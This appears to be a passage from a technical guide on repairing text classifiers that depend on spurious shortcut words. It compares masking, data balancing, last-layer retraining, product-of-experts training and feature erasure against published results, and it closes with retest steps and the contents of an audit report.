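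| Mask the word | The classifier never sees the word | Names and other words that are irrelevant to the label |
| Balance the data or add counter-examples | The word no longer predicts a label by itself | Irrelevant words, and words like "not" if there are enough varied examples |
| Retrain the last layer on balanced groups | Only the weights that turn the model's internal values into a label | Words that the model already represents separately from the real evidence |
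| Train beside a shortcut-only model | Texts that the shortcut already explains count for less | Known patterns, including ones like word overlap |
| Erase the feature | The internal values no longer reveal the word | Irrelevant words only |

### Changing the training data

The developer masks a word by replacing it with a neutral token in the training texts and in every text the classifier later receives. Removing words had mixed results for Wang and Culotta and for Wang and colleagues. *Contrastive Clustering* (2021) also reports mixed results for an anger classifier, where masking suspect tokens raised F1 on sentences prone to bias but lowered it slightly overall. Masking "Spielberg" leaves his film titles in place, and it hides the name in the rare review where it matters, such as one that calls a film "as good as early Spielberg".

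Balancing keeps the word in the training data but removes its correlation with the label. Suppose 180 favourable and 20 unfavourable training reviews mention Spielberg. The developer can discard 160 of the favourable ones, or keep them all and count each unfavourable one nine times. Discarding reviews wastes data, while counting some nine times makes the classifier depend heavily on 20 reviews that it may memorise.

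Writing new counter-examples avoids both problems. *Explore Spurious Correlations at the Concept Level in Language Models* (2023) uses a language model to write them, which saves human labour. For prompt-injection detectors, *CAPTURE* (2025) adds 339 harmless training prompts containing trigger words from NotInject, the test set of harmless sentences that detectors often flag. A detector trained on those words needs retesting with different trigger words, because Shire and Kim's detector improved mainly on prompts that resembled its new training examples.

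### Retraining the last layer

A neural classifier's last layer works much like logistic regression, except that its inputs are the network's internal values instead of word counts. If those values already represent both the name and the reviewer's opinion, the developer may only need to change how much weight each receives:

1. Train the classifier as usual.
2. Sort labelled texts into groups by whether they contain the word and which label they have.
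3. Take the same number of texts from each group.
4. Freeze the rest of the network and retrain the last layer on these texts.

Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025), in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, tested why retraining only the last layer works. They varied the size of the smaller groups from 5% to 100% of the larger ones, in both the original training data and the retraining data. Retraining clearly helped only when the retraining data were better balanced than the original data. On CivilComments, the worst-group accuracy of a retrained model was close to that of a model trained from the start on data with the same balance. The benefit therefore comes mainly from the balanced examples, and retraining one layer is a way to use them with little computation.

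On MNLI, ordinary training gave better worst-group accuracy than any version of last-layer retraining. Worst-group accuracy also fell as the groups approached equal size.

If nobody knows which word is responsible, the developer can give more weight to texts that the classifier gets wrong. Hill and colleagues examined a method that weights each text by e^(−γp), where p is the probability of the correct label, and also adjusts for class size. With γ = 4, a text with p = 0.1 counts about 25 times as much as one with p = 0.9. This gives more weight to counter-examples to the shortcut, but also to texts with wrong labels.

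### Training beside a shortcut-only model

Another repair is to train the classifier together with a small model that is given only the shortcut. *End-to-End Bias Mitigation by Modelling Biases in Corpora* (2019) describes an early version for sentence pairs, in which the small model is given only the second sentence. After training, the developer keeps only the classifier.

In the version called a product of experts, training multiplies the two models' probabilities for each label and rescales the results to add up to 1. With the 180 favourable and 20 unfavourable reviews, a model given only the name would learn to predict "favourable" with a probability of 0.9. If the main model starts at 0.5, the combined probability is also 0.9. Training corrects the main model's score by the combined prediction's error, which is 0.1 for each favourable review and 0.9 for each unfavourable one. The corrections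 linked to the name total 180 × 0.1 = 18 towards "favourable" and 20 × 0.9 = 18 towards "unfavourable", so they cancel out.

This requires knowing the shortcut. A common substitute for that knowledge is a deliberately weak model that can learn only simple patterns. However, Chew and colleagues cite research that found no single size of weak model captures shortcuts in general.

### Erasing the feature

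Erasure removes information about the word from the network's internal values. If x is the list of values for a text and z records whether the word is present, linear erasure multiplies x by a matrix P chosen so that

P · Cov(x, z) = 0

Afterwards, no linear classifier can use the values to predict whether the word was there. But x also contains the evidence for the label, and some of that evidence may lie in the direction that P removes.

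Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025), in *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal*, add a second condition, P · Cov(x, y) = Cov(x, y), which preserves the values' linear relationship with the label y. But they prove that if the developer retrains the last layer without regularisation (a penalty on large weights), every method that erases the same directions leads to the same predictions. The second condition can therefore help only when the last layer is left unchanged or retrained with such a penalty.

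### Why erasing "not" does damage

In *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, Joshi and colleagues tested erasure on RoBERTa-large models for sentence pairs. They compared an irrelevant feature ("!!" added to the end of the second sentence) with two features that the task needs (word overlap and negation). To erase a feature, they repeatedly trained a linear classifier to detect it and then removed the direction the classifier used.

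Erasing "!!" had little effect on accuracy. Erasing word overlap caused a large fall, especially for pairs that shared many words but whose second sentence didn't follow from the first, which are the pairs a repair is supposed to help. When negation was erased, accuracy held up longer, then dropped suddenly. The model has to combine "not" with the words around it, and erasing one part of the combination destroys the rest.

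Ravuru and Srivastava found similar damage with LEACE, a method that erases a feature in one step. Erasing BERT's confirmed patterns on MNLI lowered accuracy by about 15 points. In a single run on IMDB film reviews, they erased groups of sentiment words that their tests had not identified as shortcuts, and accuracy fell from 92.07% to 72.22%.

Balancing is safer for such words, but they can still affect the model. Joshi and colleagues split sentence pairs into groups with high and low word overlap, balanced the labels within each group, then trained models on one group and tested them on the other. Models trained on high-overlap pairs did poorly on low-overlap ones, although overlap had not predicted the label in training. The two groups require different knowledge. Recognising that "the whole week" means "the entire week" doesn't help a model infer that someone in northern Canada lives in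 a cold place. When the groups differed in "!!" instead of overlap, accuracy was similar whichever group the model had trained on.

They also measured how easily a linear classifier could recover each feature from the model's internal values, using a compression score that is higher when recovery is easier. Balancing cut the score for "!!" from 47.6 to 10.2, but left negation at 2.6 and changed overlap only from 3.5 to 3.6. Detecting "not" inside a repaired model therefore doesn't show that the repair failed. An auditor needs to test whether the model still treats "not" as enough by itself to determine the label.

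### No repair won on both tasks

Ravuru and Srivastava used the patterns they had confirmed to define the groups for several repairs. The table gives BERT's accuracy in percent, averaged over three training runs. HANS tests whether a model relies on word overlap, and guessing would score 50%. The last column gives the lowest accuracy among six groups of MNLI pairs, divided by label and by whether the second sentence contains a negation.

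| Repair | CivilComments, worst group | HANS | MNLI, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.97 | 52.41 | 62.07 |
| Last layer retrained on balanced groups | 71.84 | No gain | 37.93 |
| Whole model retrained on balanced groups | 67.03 | 56.84 | 68.58 |
| Product of experts | 65.96 | 63.84 | 71.26 |
| Product of experts with group weights | 64.66 | 64.99 | 73.18 |
| Erasure (LEACE) | 65.41 | 57.34 | 35.18 |

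Retraining the last layer was the best repair for CivilComments and one of the worst for MNLI. Ravuru and Srivastava suggest that BERT already separates toxic from harmless comments well, so new last-layer weights are enough to correct for identity terms. The MNLI patterns are spread across three labels, and retraining one layer can't separate them.

In the best result on CivilComments, average accuracy fell slightly, from 92.59% to 90.99%, or 16 more errors per 1,000 comments, while errors in the worst group fell from about 410 to 282 per 1,000. That worst-group accuracy of about 72% was about as good as the 70.1% that earlier research had reached with identity labels assigned by hand, even though the groups here came from patterns written as code.

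The gain of 12.58 points on HANS is large, but the repaired model still relies heavily on word overlap. HANS has three types of pair in which the second sentence reuses words from the first but doesn't follow from it. BERT's accuracy rose from 10% to 55% on the first type, from 1% to 19% on the second, and from 5% to 35% on the third. The results also varied by several points between training runs, so the two versions of product of experts are too close to rank.

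A repair can also reduce one kind of error while increasing another. Ravuru and Srivastava used product of experts on CivilComments to compare their own patterns with patterns chosen in three simpler ways. For all eight identities, the classifier repaired with their patterns wrongly flagged fewer harmless comments but missed more toxic ones. Its accuracy was up to 6.10 points higher on harmless comments and up to 5.86 points lower on toxic comments. These differences are relative to the other repairs, not the unrepaired model, whose average over the 16 groups was almost the same.

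Repairing a classifier's errors for one group may also affect other groups. *Toward Understanding Bias Correlations for Mitigation in NLP* (2022) reports that reducing gender bias in a toxicity classifier also reduced racial and religious bias, but warns that repairs for different groups can work against each other.

### Penalising important words during training

Attribution-guided masking, which Harkare and colleagues introduced in May 2026, doesn't require a list of shortcuts. As described earlier, it flags the quarter of tokens in each text with the highest importance scores. Training then minimises

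classification error + 0.1 × average of a_i² over the flagged tokens

where a_i is the importance of token i, calculated by multiplying the gradient by the values in the network's final layer. An optional third term encourages similar internal values for the original text and a copy with the flagged tokens replaced, but it made no difference to the average result on the hardest test.

On that test, which trains on reviews and tests on tweets, attribution-guided masking had an F1 gap of 0.244, and four established methods had gaps of 0.238 to 0.264. The 95% intervals for attribution-guided masking and the best of the four overlap, so the data don't show which is better. Training with attribution-guided masking also took two to three times as long as usual.

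The gap is also a poor measure of success by itself, because it shrinks if performance on reviews gets worse. On tweets, attribution-guided masking had an F1 of 0.706, while an ordinary BERT classifier trained only on Amazon reviews scored 0.720. There is little reason to prefer the method for repairing a known shortcut.

Harkare and colleagues illustrate the repair with heatmaps in which usernames and slang have become less important. This is weak evidence, because the heatmaps use the same calculation, at the same layer, that training had penalised. Ferreira, Titov and Aziz (2024) demonstrate the problem in *Explanation Regularisation through the Lens of Attributions*. They trained sentiment classifiers so that attention in the top layer would match words marked as evidence. On a scale where 100 is a perfect match, the attention score rose from 35.6 to 78.6, while the score from a method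 that traces contributions through every layer went from 58.5 to 58.4. Training had changed the importance scores without much change in what the classifier relied on.

When Ferreira and colleagues forced a match using a measure that covers all layers, other importance measures changed too, but F1 fell on every dataset they tested.

### Why a smaller drop doesn't prove a repair

The deletion drop is harder to manipulate than an attention score because it comes from running the classifier, but it can still shrink without the classifier improving. If a developer halves every weight in the toy classifier, the log-odds drop for "Spielberg" in the "dull, slow" review falls from 3.0 to 1.5, and the probability drop falls from 0.612 to 0.353. But the name still accounts for 60% of the total, and every text gets the same label as before.

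The dependence can also move to another word. Suppose the developer masks "Spielberg" and retrains, and the new classifier gives "Steven" a weight of +3.0. Deleting "Spielberg" from "Steven Spielberg directs a dull, slow film" now has no effect, but the classifier still gives "favourable" a probability of 0.731. *Shortcut Learning in In-Context Learning* (2024), a survey, cites evidence that weakening one shortcut increases dependence on others.

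A repair that really reduces the shift can still make predictions worse. In Ravuru and Srivastava's rewriting test, retraining BERT's last layer reduced the average shift by 62.3%, but on MNLI the same repair cut worst-group accuracy from 62.07% to 37.93%. They don't state which task the 62.3% refers to, so the two figures may come from different classifiers. Still, a developer who looked only at the shift would have approved the repair.

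### The retest

The retest should use texts that played no part in the repair. Ravuru and Srivastava kept their rewritten texts out of training for this reason. If the developer tries several repairs, one set of texts should decide between them and another should provide the final figures, because the winner of a comparison is partly lucky. The retest then has five steps:

1. Repeat the deletion drops for the suspect word, a control word and some genuine words, using the same replacement and scale as before.
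2. Rank all the words again and look for any that have risen, especially ones that often occur with the suspect word. Delete these together with it.
3. Insert the word into texts with the opposite label.
4. Measure accuracy on the counter-evidence group, and on texts where the word points to the correct label.
5. Measure average accuracy, with false alarms and missed cases for each group.

In a hypothetical retest of the neural film-review classifier, the developer has masked "Spielberg" in the training data but not in the texts it classifies.

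| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Predictions that flip without "Spielberg" | 46 of 200 | 7 of 200 |
| Predictions that flip without a control word | 4 of 200 | 4 of 200 |
| Predictions that flip without "Jaws" | 3 of 60 | 17 of 60 |
| Unfavourable reviews naming Spielberg, labelled favourable | 32 of 80 | 27 of 80 |
| Other unfavourable reviews, labelled favourable | 80 of 800 | 82 of 800 |
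| Average accuracy | 91.0% | 90.8% |

Deleting the name now flips 85% fewer predictions, but the classifier still mislabels a third of the unfavourable reviews that mention Spielberg. It now relies on a film title instead. The developer could mask his film titles as well, but adding unfavourable reviews of his films would be better, because that would reduce the classifier's reliance on all the related words at once.

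The auditor has to retest the exact model that will go into use. When Ravuru and Srivastava ran one version of last-layer retraining on BERT three times, changing only the random seed, MNLI accuracy was 51.5%, 72.1% and 79.7%. Comparing words' importance scores can't replace the accuracy tests. Harkare and colleagues measured in three ways how much words' importance changed between datasets, and none of the measures correlated meaningfully with the loss of performance (the highest correlation was 0.21).

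### Repair, restrict or withdraw

The developer should set a limit on counter-evidence errors before the retest, based on the harm each error does. If the repaired classifier stays within that limit and hasn't become worse for another group, the developer can deploy it.

Restriction makes sense when the problem affects a small, recognisable set of texts. If one comment in 1,000 contains the word, a site with a million comments can send 1,000 of them to moderators and let the classifier handle the rest. Restriction doesn't work for shortcuts based on style or topic, which a word search can't find. When the classifier is a commercial language model that the developer can't retrain, restriction may be the only option besides masking the input or changing the prompt.

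Withdrawing the classifier is the right decision if no repair meets the limit and people can't catch the errors in time, as when a filter automatically blocks urgent messages. It is also right if the classifier has little accuracy left once the shortcut stops working.

### What the audit report should state

Another auditor should be able to repeat the work from the report, and the person responsible for the classifier should be able to see what remains wrong. The report should state:

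- the version of the classifier, the source of the test texts and the uses the audit covers
- how the auditor chose the words, what replaced each deleted word, and the threshold set in advance
- the drops and flip rates for suspect and control words, with the number of texts and a 95% interval
- who judged whether each word was evidence, and what question they answered
- every repair the developer tried, including those that failed, with results from each training run
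- accuracy before and after the repair, on average and for each group, with false alarms and missed cases listed separately
- the shortcuts that remain, any restrictions on use, and what would trigger another audit, such as new training data or a change in how often the word occurs with each label
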